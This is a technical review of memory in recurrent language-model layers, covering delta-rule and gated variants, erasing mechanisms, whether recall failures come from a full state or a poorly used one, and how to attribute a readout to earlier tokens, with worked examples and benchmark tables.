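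$$S_t = \hat S_t + \kappa\,(v - \hat S_t^\top k)^\top, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\hat P k}{r + k^\top \hat P k}$$

where $\hat S_t$ and $\hat P$ are the state and its uncertainty after any forgetting, and r is the assumed noise in the new value. Replacing $\hat P$ with a multiple of the identity matrix makes κ a multiple of k, which gives the delta rule.

In the tilted example with r = 0 and no forgetting, the filter starts with P as the identity. The first pair removes all uncertainty along $k_1$. For the second pair, κ = (0, 1.25) is perpendicular to $k_1$, so the second write leaves the first pair intact. The result is the least-squares matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−2.75, 1.75).

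The filter can replace an old value only if its model allows the map to drift over time. Without drift and with little noise, the second value written for a key moves the readout halfway to that value, the third moves it a third of the way, and so on, so the readout averages the values. The drift term raises the uncertainty between writes, so a new value counts for more. In trained layers, the size of this term depends on the current token.

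For a 128-by-128 state, the full matrix P takes as much memory as the state, and its update is hard to compute in parallel during training. Bui and colleagues therefore test two approximations. Diagonal KDN stores one uncertainty value per key dimension, which adds only 128 numbers per head, and Isotropic KDN stores one value per head.

The diagonal version can't represent uncertainty about a particular combination of key dimensions. Suppose r = 1 and a key spreads evenly over 128 dimensions. The exact filter halves its uncertainty along that key after one write, but the diagonal version reduces it by only 0.8%, so it would write almost as strongly the next time. Bui and colleagues compensate by multiplying each reduction's effect by a constant, usually $d_k$. This restores the halving in the example but also halves the uncertainty for keys unrelated to the one just written.

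### Separate strengths for erasing and writing

In the delta rule, the same β sets how much of the old value to remove and how much of the new one to add. Gated DeltaNet-2 uses two gates instead, an erase gate b with one entry per key dimension and a write gate w with one entry per value dimension:

$$S_t = \bar S_t + k\,\big( w \odot v - \bar S_t^\top (b \odot k) \big)^\top$$

Here $\bar S_t$ is the old state after KDA's forget gates have scaled each row, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If every entry of both gates equals β, the formula becomes KDA's update.

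When all entries of the erase gate have the same value b, reading the key after the write returns $(1-b)\,\bar S_t^\top k + w \odot v$. The layer can then erase a value without writing a new one, by setting b = 1 and w = 0, or add a value without erasing anything, neither of which is possible with a single β.

Unequal entries in b can also create crosstalk. For example, the keys $k = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $k' = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ are perpendicular. If the state already stores a value $v'$ under $k'$ and b = (1, 0), then $b \odot k$ is not perpendicular to $k'$, so the write subtracts $0.5\,v'$ from what the state returns for $k$. The ordinary delta rule would subtract nothing, because the state held no value under $k$.

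Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They report that Gated DeltaNet-2 had better overall results than Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Mamba-3 variants in language modelling, commonsense reasoning and retrieval. The largest gains were on tests from RULER, a benchmark for long texts, including one in which the model must retrieve one of several key-value pairs hidden in a text.

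Bui and colleagues trained the same kinds of layer themselves and got mixed results. Their 750-million-parameter models saw 50 billion tokens and their 1.3-billion-parameter models 100 billion. None of the models in the table has attention layers. The scores are percentages of correct answers in the multi-key test, for texts of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens:

| Layer | 750 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
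| --- | --- | --- |
| KDA | 32.6 / 29.8 / 24.2 | 47.4 / 38.8 / 26.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 27.8 / 25.6 / 22.0 | 50.6 / 44.0 / 31.4 |
| Isotropic KDN | 30.4 / 25.4 / 22.2 | 41.6 / 29.8 / 23.4 |
| Diagonal KDN | 41.0 / 36.4 / 29.6 | 62.2 / 47.4 / 33.8 |
| Mamba-3 (MIMO version) | 50.2 / 36.0 / 25.0 | 51.6 / 42.4 / 30.4 |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that Gated DeltaNet-2 scores higher than KDA at the larger model size, but it scores lower at the smaller one. On six retrieval tasks with real documents, however, its average at the larger size is below KDA's, 32.1% against 33.8%. The benefit of separate gates therefore seems to depend on the model size and the test.

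Diagonal KDN beats KDA in every column and has the highest average on the real documents, at 34.9%. Isotropic KDN does worse than KDA in the multi-key test, which suggests that a single uncertainty value per head is too coarse to protect individual pairs. Mamba-3 roughly matches or beats Gated DeltaNet-2, although it has no delta-rule correction. The test doesn't require one because it never assigns a new value to an old key.

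### Erasing under a different key

Gated DeltaNet-2 still erases around the key it is writing to. Sometimes the outdated value is stored elsewhere. If a text states that Anna has handed the keys to Ben, a layer might write "keys" under Ben and also need to remove it under Anna. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, add a second learned direction e of length one for this purpose:

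$$S_t = (I - \beta k k^\top)(I - \gamma e e^\top)\, D_t S_{t-1} + \beta k v^\top$$

$D_t$ applies the row-by-row forget gates. The next factor multiplies what the state returns for e by 1 − γ and doesn't change what it returns for queries perpendicular to e. The delta rule then writes the new pair. Erasing comes before writing because erasing afterward could remove part of the new value.

Li and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared this design (EDA) with other recurrent layers in hybrid models where one layer in four uses full attention. They trained each model on 400 billion tokens. The table gives average scores over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The last column gives the averages after another 80 billion tokens of training on longer texts.

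| Layer | 2.5 billion parameters | 25 billion, 2.8 billion active per token | The same after long-text training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gated DeltaNet | 27.58 | 48.16 | 57.37 |
| KDA | 27.81 | 48.31 | 58.31 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 28.14 | – | – |
| EDA | 28.44 | 49.38 | 58.45 |

After the long-text training, EDA's lead over KDA shrinks from 1.07 points to 0.14. On RULER, EDA is ahead of KDA and Gated DeltaNet for texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and close to both from 32,000 to 128,000. These scores are weak evidence about the recurrent state, because the full-attention layers can also look up earlier tokens.

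Measurements inside the model show that the erase direction is at least distinct from the write key. The average absolute cosine between them is 0.105, compared with about 0.07 for random directions in 128 dimensions. The layer relies most on the separate erase step where the forget gates remove little. Where the gates keep at least 90% of the state on average, this step accounts for 69% of the combined strength of all three ways of removing content.

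Erasing along the learned direction changes the current readout by 6.4% on average, compared with 14.3% for random directions. Li and colleagues interpret the smaller change as controlled cleanup. But the change would also be small if the learned direction pointed to a part of the state that held little content. They also have not linked individual erasures to better predictions.

KDA does better than EDA in a direct test of whether old values can still be read with their original keys. This is expected, because EDA erases more. Finding out whether the erased values were outdated would take a test with reassigned keys, like the one Schlag and colleagues used in 2021, but in a trained language model.

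## Telling a full state from a poorly used one

Trained recurrent language models may recall details less well than Transformers because their state is too small for the text, or because they have not learned to write the right pairs into it, keep them and read them back. A larger state would help in the first case, and different training or better gates in the second. Both can apply to the same model, which can use its state badly at 100 pairs and still run out of room at 100,000.

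### Recall falls as the number of facts grows

The most direct evidence for a full state comes from tests that fix the length of the text and vary only the number of facts in it. In *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-Mamba-Inst-7B lists of 15 to 160 random key-value pairs, each followed by one of the keys from the list, and padded every text to 1,200 tokens. Accuracy was slightly above 80% for short lists and fell as the lists grew, until the model recalled only a few of the facts. The model had trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, so the length of the input can't explain the drop.

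Ben-Kish and colleagues call this a memory overflow. They reproduced it in two-layer Mamba models trained to retrieve up to 128 facts from 384-token texts. The models had 64 to 512 channels, with 1 to 16 state entries per channel. Larger states held more facts, but most models could not retrieve all 128. By the M/32 rule from the earlier recall tests, only three of the twenty possible combinations could hold 128 pairs in a single layer. A lack of storage could therefore explain why most of these small models failed.

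A full state is a less convincing explanation for the 7-billion-parameter model. With 4,096 channels and 16 entries per channel, M is 65,536 per layer, enough for about 2,000 pairs by the same rule. Even if a layer stored each of the 1,200 tokens as a separate pair, the recall law would predict over 99% accuracy with 65,000 candidate values. Real keys and values are less well spread than the law assumes, and Mamba's channels all share the same 16-dimensional keys. But these effects would have to reduce capacity more than tenfold for 160 facts to be too many. The experiment shows that recall falls as the number of facts grows, but not that the state was full.

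Ben-Kish and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no training. They split the text into chunks, run the model on each chunk together with the question, and continue from the chunk that gives the most confident prediction. This almost solves the random-pair task. On LongBench, which covers 16 kinds of long-text task, it improves the overall scores of four recurrent models by 14% to 51%.

A model can answer better from a random chunk of a text than from the whole text. On HotPotQA questions with texts of over 8,000 tokens, Falcon-Mamba scores 18.4 with the whole text, 27.6 with a random 3,000-token chunk and 35.2 with the chunk on which it is most confident. An overloaded state would produce this pattern, but so could poor use of a state with spare capacity, because a shorter text contains fewer distracting passages and puts the answer closer to the question.

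### States too large for their training texts

A state can also become overloaded because the model never learned to clear it. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Mamba-2 models on finding a five-digit passkey in a long, repetitive text. All but the smallest model were nearly perfect up to their training length of 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero, even for passkeys close to the end, which a model that had only forgotten old content would still have found.

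Chen and colleagues conclude that the models forget too little. In one layer, three of the eight heads they inspected kept over 99.7% of the first token's write after 8,000 tokens. Adding some forgetting without retraining improved predictions on long texts. In one version, they multiplied every forget gate by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. The gate factor alone leaves 44% of a key-value pair after 8,192 tokens and less than 4% after 32,768.

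One explanation is that training doesn't push a model to learn to forget when its state has room for the whole training text. Early checkpoints of a 370-million-parameter model trained on 512-token texts forgot old tokens. With more training, the model recalled more within 512 tokens and less beyond them. Across model sizes, training texts had to be about 5,200 tokens longer for every additional million numbers in the model's total state for the model to learn to forget.

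After further training on longer texts, the 370-million-parameter model found passkeys almost perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens. A passkey is one small fact in repetitive filler, so this test is weak evidence of how many pairs the state can hold. But it shows that a model can overload its state because of the texts it was trained on, and that a larger state can make this more likely.

### Where recurrent language models fall behind

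In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto examine recall in language models that differ mainly in how they combine information across tokens. They trained a softmax Transformer and four recurrent models, each with about 340 million parameters, on 15 billion tokens of educational web text. Each training text had 4,096 tokens.

As in *Zoology*, they measured the prediction loss on tokens that complete a rare two-token sequence seen earlier in the text, here 1.7% of the data. The researchers also looked at rare single tokens on their second appearance, and separated cases where the token before was the same as the first time. The table shows how much higher each recurrent model's prediction loss is than the Transformer's, in nats:

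| Predicted token | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not part of a repeated rare sequence | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| repeated rare sequence, up to 511 tokens back | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| repeated rare sequence, 512 or more tokens back | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| rare token after a different token, 512 or more back | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
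| rare token after the same token, 512 or more back | +0.66 | +0.85 | +0.63 | +0.52 |

A difference of 0.85 nats means the model typically gives the right token less than half the probability the Transformer does. The recurrent models fall furthest behind when an exact cue points to a distant token, the kind of lookup that MQAR imitates.

Ordinary questions can hide this weakness. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in TriviaQA documents with unrelated words so that a model could not answer from general knowledge. With the original prompt, the Transformer produced the replacement 16.4% of the time and KDA 14.4%. When the prompt instead repeated the four words before the answer in the document, the rates rose to 73.8% and 60.3%.

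### The same state after training on copying

These losses show where the model is weak but not why. To test whether the cause was limited storage or training, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained their DeltaNet model further on copying, without changing its architecture or state size. The model has 20 layers, each with 131,072 numbers in its state. All the copying tests used ordinary text and teacher forcing.

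Before this extra training, DeltaNet copied passages of 2,048 tokens with 56% accuracy, and the Transformer copied them with 95.4%. DeltaNet can predict about half the tokens of a passage it hasn't seen, so it gained little from the source. The source and copy together just fit into the training length. A passage of 2,048 tokens is only M/64 pairs for one layer, and the recall law predicts almost no errors at that load.

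After fine-tuning, the same model copied 4,096 tokens with 99.8% accuracy and 16,384 tokens with 62%. Further training on longer passages raised accuracy at 16,384 tokens to 98%. By the recall law, a single layer of this size would get only about 4% of 16,384 random tokens right. The model probably spreads the passage over several layers, and the predictability of ordinary text also helps.

This is the strongest evidence against a storage limit, because the state that failed at 2,048 tokens later handled far more. It does not show that the model could do this without losing other abilities. Fine-tuning made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, reducing its accuracy on text without an earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%.

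### Changing the training objective

Lindqvist and Orvieto next tried to improve recall with less compute by changing the last 20% of ordinary training in two ways. First, they copied spans of text, averaging 64 tokens, to later places in the same training text, aiming for copies to make up 10% of all tokens.

The second was to give more weight to tokens that a longer context makes easier to predict. For each token, the researchers compared its log probability given the full context with its log probability given a context of at most 512 tokens. With Δ for the difference, the weight is

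$$w = \begin{cases} \min(e^{\Delta},\, 5) & \text{if } \Delta > 1 \text{ and the short context has at least 128 tokens} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A token gets a weight of 4 if the longer context makes it four times as likely, but its weight stays at 1 if the longer context makes it only twice as likely (Δ = 0.69). The rule can't raise the weight of a token that depends on a distant cue the model hasn't yet learned to use, whereas the copied spans add new places where earlier context helps prediction.

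The next table gives average accuracy on two tests of extracting details from documents and four question-answering tests, and average perplexity on two language-modelling tests:

| Model and training | Extraction | Question answering | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KDA, standard | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
| KDA, both changes in the last 20% | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
| KDA, both changes throughout | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |
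| Transformer, standard | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
| Transformer, both changes in the last 20% | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |

Across the four recurrent models, making both changes in the last 20% of training raises extraction accuracy by 18.5 points on average and perplexity by 2.0. For distant rare sequences, all four then have a lower loss than the Transformer with standard training. But the Transformer also improves with the same training, so the recurrent models' disadvantage shrinks only by about a third, from 0.33–0.56 nats to 0.22–0.34 nats.

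Training therefore accounts for part of the gap. The rest could come from the size of the state, the linear readout, or learned behavior that these two changes don't correct. Most settings have only one trained model, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

### When the question comes first

If the question comes before the text, a model only has to keep the answer. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested this with a version of the phone-book test. The prompt names a person, lists names with ten-digit numbers, and then asks for that person's number, which contains about 33 bits of information. The test used two pretrained Mamba-2 models, an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and Mistral's 7.3-billion-parameter Codestral-Mamba.

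Accuracy still fell as the phone books grew. Yarden and colleagues then put the word "target" in front of the right entry. This more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy on long phone books, although accuracy still declined slowly with length.

Lack of storage is an unlikely cause. Each layer's state has about a million numbers, enough for roughly 33,000 pairs by the M/32 rule. The longest phone books for the Nvidia model had 200 entries, or 2,000 digits, so even storing each digit as a separate pair should not have filled the state.

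To find out where the number got lost, the researchers trained linear classifiers to read the answer from the models' state, using a version of the task with 20 professions instead of phone numbers. With the flag, the classifiers found the answer more reliably and in earlier layers. Much of the loss therefore happens while the model writes and keeps the answer, before reading it back.

Mamba's step size $\Delta_t$ controls how strongly a layer writes the current token and how much the old state fades. Yarden and colleagues recorded its values at the ten digits of the right number in the flagged text. Inserting these values into the run without the flag raised accuracy almost to the flagged level, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unflagged level. Multiplying the step sizes at the same ten digits by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100% or close to zero.

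The gates go wrong partly because the information they need arrives late in the model. Each layer computes its step size from its current representation of the token. With the flag, a classifier could tell the right entry from the others after one or two layers. Without the flag, that took about ten layers, and the gates reflected the difference only several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that matter most for the answer had already updated their states.

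The gate experiments show that a better write can let the model recover the answer, but boosting the right ten tokens requires knowing where the answer is. The experiments also don't rule out crosstalk, because a stronger write makes the answer stand out from the other entries. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the poor writes come from training or from Mamba computing each gate from a single token's representation. Their evidence comes from two Mamba-2 models and one synthetic task.

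### A few heads that do the reading

A model can also fail when it reads its state. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traces retrieval in both Transformers and state-space models to a few specialised heads. Gather heads pick out relevant information from the text, and aggregate heads combine it for the answer. State-space models perform the aggregate step less sharply than Transformers, according to Yarden and colleagues' summary of this work.

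Such a weakness would fit the arithmetic of a linear readout, where scaling up the query vector magnifies the right value and the crosstalk equally. It is also intermediate between a full state and a poorly used one, because the information may be in the state but the model can't separate it well enough. Either a larger state or a few attention layers could help.

If only a few heads retrieve details, the layer's total state size also overstates the memory available for recall. For example, if one head out of eight does all the lookups, the relevant M is an eighth of the total. Training more heads to retrieve details would then let the model recall more pairs with the same state size.

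### Low-rank states

The state itself can show whether a model uses all of its memory. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, measure this with the singular values of the state, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which give its strength along separate directions. They define the effective rank and the rank utilization as

$$\text{er}(S) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}, \qquad u(S) = \frac{\text{er}(S)}{\min(d_k, d_v)}$$

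The value of $u$ is 1 when all directions are equally strong and close to $1/\min(d_k, d_v)$ when one direction dominates. Nazari and Rusch confirm earlier findings that trained states have a few strong directions and many weak ones.

Reading from an uneven state can amplify errors in the query. Nazari and Rusch prove that, in the worst case, a small relative error in the query grows by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{u}$ in the readout, where $u$ is the utilization. At a utilization of 4%, that factor is at least 5. The worst case occurs when the query points along the state's weakest direction and the error points along its strongest.

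They also removed key and query channels from trained models with 370 million to 9 billion parameters. Removing half the channels, and so half the state, often raised perplexity only modestly, even before retraining. *The Key to State Reduction in Linear Attention*, an ICLR 2026 abstract that appears to describe the same work, calls the increase minor.

This suggests that much of the state contributes little to ordinary prediction, but perplexity is a poor test of recall. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's data, repeated rare sequences make up 1.7% of tokens. Raising the loss on each of these tokens by 0.5 nats would increase overall perplexity by less than 1%. A reduced model could therefore lose much of its recall while its perplexity barely changes. In Nazari and Rusch's tests on long texts, purely recurrent models recall distant information poorly, while a Qwen3.5 hybrid still recalls it, possibly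 because of its attention layers.

A full state can also have a low effective rank. By random-matrix theory, a 128-by-128 plain sum of random pairs has an effective rank of about 5 with ten pairs, 19 with 128 pairs and 29 with 985 pairs, the half-way point for 4,096 candidates. Adding more pairs raises it to at most about 32, so even an overfull state has a utilization of only about 25%.

A direction shared by many keys and values can lower the effective rank much further. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 127 singular values of 1 has an effective rank of 2.3, although the 127 weaker directions contain 56% of its power. A query that avoids the strong direction could still read pairs stored in the weaker ones.

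### A diagnosis in four steps

Four tests can help distinguish between the two explanations for a particular model. The first is a simple calculation, and the last takes the most compute because it requires new training.

| Test | Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the load with the estimate | load far below it | poor use is more likely | whether similar keys or unneeded writes fill the state |
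| | load near or above it | storing everything may be impossible | whether the model could keep only what matters |
| Put the question first | recall recovers | the model can select and keep an answer | whether it could also store the whole text |
| | recall stays poor | the model selects, keeps or reads badly | whether training or architecture is to blame |
| Measure the state's rank | far below that of random pairs | a few directions dominate | whether the weak directions hold useful pairs |
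| | similar to that of random pairs | the content is well spread | whether the content is useful |
| Fine-tune on copying | copying recovers | the state had enough room | whether the model can keep its other skills |
| | copying stays poor | storage may be the limit | whether better training would succeed |

For the first test, the load should include everything the layer writes, not just the facts in the questions. M should be the state size of a single layer, because nobody knows in advance how many layers will help. To allow for similar keys, the estimate can use the effective key dimension, measured on real text. Loads between M/32 and M/16 are too close to the estimate to give a clear result.

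The second test should compare two prompts with the same text and final request, one of which also has the question at the beginning. Running a Transformer of similar size on both shows whether the prompt itself is confusing. If recall stays poor even with the question first, adding a flag next to the answer helps narrow down the cause. A large improvement with the flag suggests that the model hadn't recognised the relevant entry in time. If the flag changes nothing, the model may be keeping or reading the answer badly. This test doesn't work for copying.

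Rank should be measured separately for each head and at several points in the text, then compared with the rank of a simulated state of the same dimensions that sums the same number of random key-value pairs. For layers with forget gates or the delta rule, the simulation should include those updates. Repeating a recall test after removing the state's weak directions then shows whether they held anything the task needs, and perplexity can't replace that test.

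Fine-tuning should leave the architecture and state size unchanged. The copying test needs the usual control without the source, and a test on ordinary text is needed to measure how much performance the model loses there by learning the new skill. Teacher forcing is the better measure of storage. Lindqvist and Orvieto's KDA model, trained with both changes throughout, found a number hidden in ordinary text in 99%, 40% and 97% of cases at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, while its token accuracy with teacher forcing was 100%, 95% and 100%.

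If copying stays poor, the next step is to repeat the fine-tuning with a larger state and several learning rates and seeds, then check for the same signs of failed training as in the MQAR tests.

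## Splitting a readout into the contributions of earlier tokens

Softmax attention computes a weight for every earlier token, which gives a first estimate of how much each token contributed to the readout. A recurrent layer computes no such weights because it reads only the state. Its readout is still an exact sum of contributions from earlier tokens if the keys, queries, gates and write strengths are held fixed. Other exact sums are possible, though, and a token's term often differs from the change in the readout if that token were removed.

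### Unrolled weights

The unrolled weight $w_{t,i}$ is the coefficient of token i's value in the readout at token t. For an additive state with a forget gate, it is $(q_t \cdot k_i) \prod_{j=i+1}^{t} \alpha_j$, as in the earlier sum.

In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) write the product of the gates from token $i+1$ to token $t$ as $\gamma_t / \gamma_i$, where $\gamma_t$ is the product of all gates up to token $t$. The decay between any two tokens is therefore the ratio of two values of a single running product.

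Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, unroll the delta rule in the same way. The weight of token i is then

$$w_{t,i} = \beta_i\, k_i^\top (I - \beta_{i+1} k_{i+1} k_{i+1}^\top) \cdots (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, q_t$$

In Gated DeltaNet, each bracket also carries the forget gate of its token.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. We start with r equal to the query and go through the tokens from the latest to the earliest. At each token, we compute the weight $w = \beta\,(k \cdot r)$, then subtract $w k$ from r. A token's weight is therefore β times the dot product of its key and what remains of the query after the subtractions for later tokens.

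For the tilted keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ with β = 1, reading with $k_1$ gives the second token a weight of 0.6. This leaves r = (0.64, −0.48), so the first token gets a weight of 0.64. These weights match the readout $0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ found earlier.

The query (0, 1) is perpendicular to $k_1$, so the first token would have no weight in a plain sum. Under the delta rule, the first token has weight −0.48 and the second has weight 0.8. The first weight is negative because the second write subtracted $0.6\,v_1$ along $k_2$, and reading with this query returns 0.8 times that subtraction.

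Each weight depends on every later key and write strength, but not on earlier keys or any values. A token's weight can therefore change between two readings with the same query if the layer writes in between.

The same backward pass works for layers with a gate per row. For KDA, the pass also multiplies r by the row gates after each subtraction. For the Gated DeltaNet-2 layer of Hatamizadeh and colleagues, it subtracts a multiple of the gated erase key instead of the write key. Both layers still have one weight per token and head, whereas the first Mamba has one per token and channel because its decay differs between channels.

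The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has 30 Gated DeltaNet layers with 32 value heads each, so every position has 960 separate weighted sums over the earlier text. Combining the weights into one number per token requires deciding which output matters.

### A right answer with a fifth of the weight

Suppose a 128-by-128 state holds 500 random key-value pairs as a plain sum, and the layer reads one value using its key. By the top-1 estimate, the correct value scores highest among 4,096 candidates about 95% of the time.

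The right token has a weight of 1. The other 499 weights are small, but by the earlier crosstalk estimate their squares add up to 499/128, or about 3.9. The right token's share of the squared weight is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 + 499/128} \approx 0.20$$

Random values are nearly perpendicular, so this is also the token's approximate share of the readout's squared length, the measure Zhong and colleagues use to compare signal and noise. The readout points about 63 degrees away from the right value, but it usually leads to the right choice.

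The right token still has by far the largest weight. The largest of the other 499 is typically about 0.3, so ranking tokens by weight puts the right one first. Percentages are less reliable. The right token's share drops below 3% when measured by absolute weight instead of squared weight. Signed weights don't give a usable percentage, because the other 499 often add up to −2 or +2, which can make the total negative.

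The right token's share is very different in the score of the right answer, $v_1$. Token i adds $w_i\,(v_i \cdot v_1)$ to this score. The right token adds 1, and each of the others typically adds or subtracts about 1/128. The squares of these small contributions add up to only 0.03, so the right token accounts for 97% of the sum of all the squared contributions.

So the same token contributes a fifth of the readout and nearly all of the right answer's score. The share of the readout is the relevant figure if the later layers use the whole vector, and the share of the score is relevant if they only compare the vector with candidate values.

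In the 5% of cases where a wrong candidate wins, the winner is sometimes a stored value whose key happens to be close to the query. But a candidate that appears nowhere in the list can also win through hundreds of small overlaps, and then no single token explains the mistake.

### What removing a write changes

The removal effect of a write is the change in the readout when the recurrence runs again without that write. In an additive state, it equals the write's unrolled weight times its value, provided the gates stay the same.

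The delta rule is different, because each write also removes old content. Write i changes the state by $\beta_i k_i (v_i - v_i^{\text{old}})^\top$, where $v_i^{\text{old}}$ is what the state returned for $k_i$ just before. Later updates carry this difference forward in the same way as any other content, so the removal effect is

$$w_{t,i}\,(v_i - v_i^{\text{old}})$$

In the tilted example, the state returned $0.6\,v_1$ for $k_2$ before the second write. Removing that write therefore subtracts $0.6\,v_2 - 0.36\,v_1$ from the readout, instead of $0.6\,v_2$. This leaves $v_1$, which the layer would have returned without the second pair.

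Yang and colleagues give a second exact sum in their paper on parallel training. A delta-rule state is a plain sum of $k_i u_i^\top$, where $u_i = \beta_i (v_i - v_i^{\text{old}})$ is the correction the layer wrote at token i. The readout is therefore the sum of $(q_t \cdot k_i)\, u_i$, which weights each correction by the ordinary match between query and key. They use this form to avoid building the full state at every token during training, but it also splits a readout exactly, as the unrolled weights do.

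The results for the tilted pairs, read with $k_1$:

| Method | First token | Second token | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrolled weights | $0.64\,v_1$ | $0.6\,v_2$ | $0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ |
| Stored corrections | $v_1$ | $0.6\,v_2 - 0.36\,v_1$ | $0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ |
| Removal effects | $0.64\,v_1$ | $0.6\,v_2 - 0.36\,v_1$ | $0.28\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ |

The contributions in each of the first two rows add up to the readout, but the rows differ in which token the erased $0.36\,v_1$ is subtracted from. Unrolled weights subtract it from the first token, whose value became weaker, and stored corrections subtract it from the second token, which did the erasing. Removal effects subtract it from both tokens, so their total is $0.36\,v_1$ less than the readout.

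The measures can differ widely when a statement is repeated. If a layer writes the same value twice under the same key with β = 1, the second write's correction is zero. The unrolled weights are 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, while the stored corrections attribute the whole readout to the first. Both removal effects are zero because either write alone is enough, although removing both leaves nothing to read.

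In Gated DeltaNet-2, a token can erase a stored value without writing a new one. Such a token contributes nothing to the sum of unrolled values, but it still affects the readout, because removing its update would bring the old value back.

Forget gates raise a similar problem. In the earlier example with a gate of 0.5 before the second write, the additive state returns $0.5\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ for $k_1$. Removing only the second write leaves $0.5\,v_1$, while removing its gate as well leaves $v_1$. The description of a removal experiment therefore has to specify whether the gate is also removed.

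### One state with many histories

All of these calculations need a record of what the layer wrote, because different texts can lead to the same state matrix. A plain sum, for instance, doesn't record the order of its pairs.

The state doesn't even determine which key-value pairs were written to it. The state with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2) came from the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the values (2, 1) and (−1, 2), but the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) with the values (0.4, 2.2) and (−2.2, 0.4) give the same matrix. Any set of perpendicular unit keys that spans the key space also gives this matrix, if each key's value is what the state returns for that key.

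Knowing all the keys and values doesn't always remove the ambiguity. The 128-by-128 matrices form a space of 16,384 dimensions, so any 16,385 outer products are linearly dependent. That means there are coefficients $c_i$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_i c_i\, k_i v_i^\top = 0$$

For any number $t$, adding $t c_i$ to the strength of every write $i$ leaves the state unchanged. In general, once there are more than $d_k d_v$ pairs, the state does not determine how strongly the layer wrote each one.

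A single readout is even more ambiguous, because it contains only $d_v$ numbers. If $d_v = 128$ and there are more than 128 earlier values, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same readout. Fitting the readout as a combination of earlier values therefore can't recover the weights the layer applied.

Under the delta rule, the order of writes matters, but a later write can completely erase an earlier one. If a second write under the same key has β = 1, the final state does not depend on the first value.

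A correct split therefore requires saving the keys and gates as the model processes the text, or running the model again on the same text. In the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the keys of one recurrent layer are 2,048 numbers per token, twice as many as a full-attention layer caches for its keys and values combined. Saving the keys and gates for every token gives up the constant memory use that makes recurrent layers attractive.

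With such a record, one can check how much of a token is still readable. In the V-CoLA study, Jiang and colleagues compared the value written for each image token with what the final state of Qwen3.5-9B returns for that token's key. The retention rate is fairly high in early layers but below 20% in deeper ones, and it falls as the number of image tokens grows.

How well a token is retained does not show how much it contributes to the answer. Both tokens in the repeated statement would score perfectly on retention, although removing either one changes nothing. A token can also affect the answer without being readable at the end. Jiang and colleagues note that a layer may pass a token's information directly to the next layer instead of keeping it in its own state.

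### Tokens are mixed before they are written

So far, "token i" has meant whatever the layer wrote at position i, which often contains information from other tokens. Before writing, many recurrent layers apply a short convolution that replaces each vector with a weighted mix of itself and the few before it.

Suppose the convolution combines 0.7 of the current vector with 0.3 of the previous one. If the recurrence gives position i a weight of $w_i$, the original vector at position i has a total weight of $0.7\,w_i + 0.3\,w_{i+1}$, because part of it was written one position later. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, include this step in a matrix for the whole Mamba layer:

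$$H = W'\, \hat{\alpha}\, Z\, M$$

Here M is the convolution, Z the activation function that follows it, $\hat{\alpha}$ the matrix of unrolled weights, and W′ the output gate. Z and W′ only rescale each position, while M and $\hat{\alpha}$ mix positions. In a test on images, leaving out the convolution made the resulting maps match object outlines less well, and pixel accuracy fell from 79.6% to 70.0%.

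The convolution can also move information to a different position. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studies sentences in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. In layer 39, the contribution that stays in the state appears one token after each name. Tests of the convolution's separate positions showed that it shifts the names forward. A map of the unrolled weights would therefore highlight the token after each name.

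*Towards Universality* (2024) finds the same delay when Mamba continues a sequence it has seen before. The convolution merges neighbouring tokens before the layer stores them, but the paper does not explain why the model tends to do this one position late.

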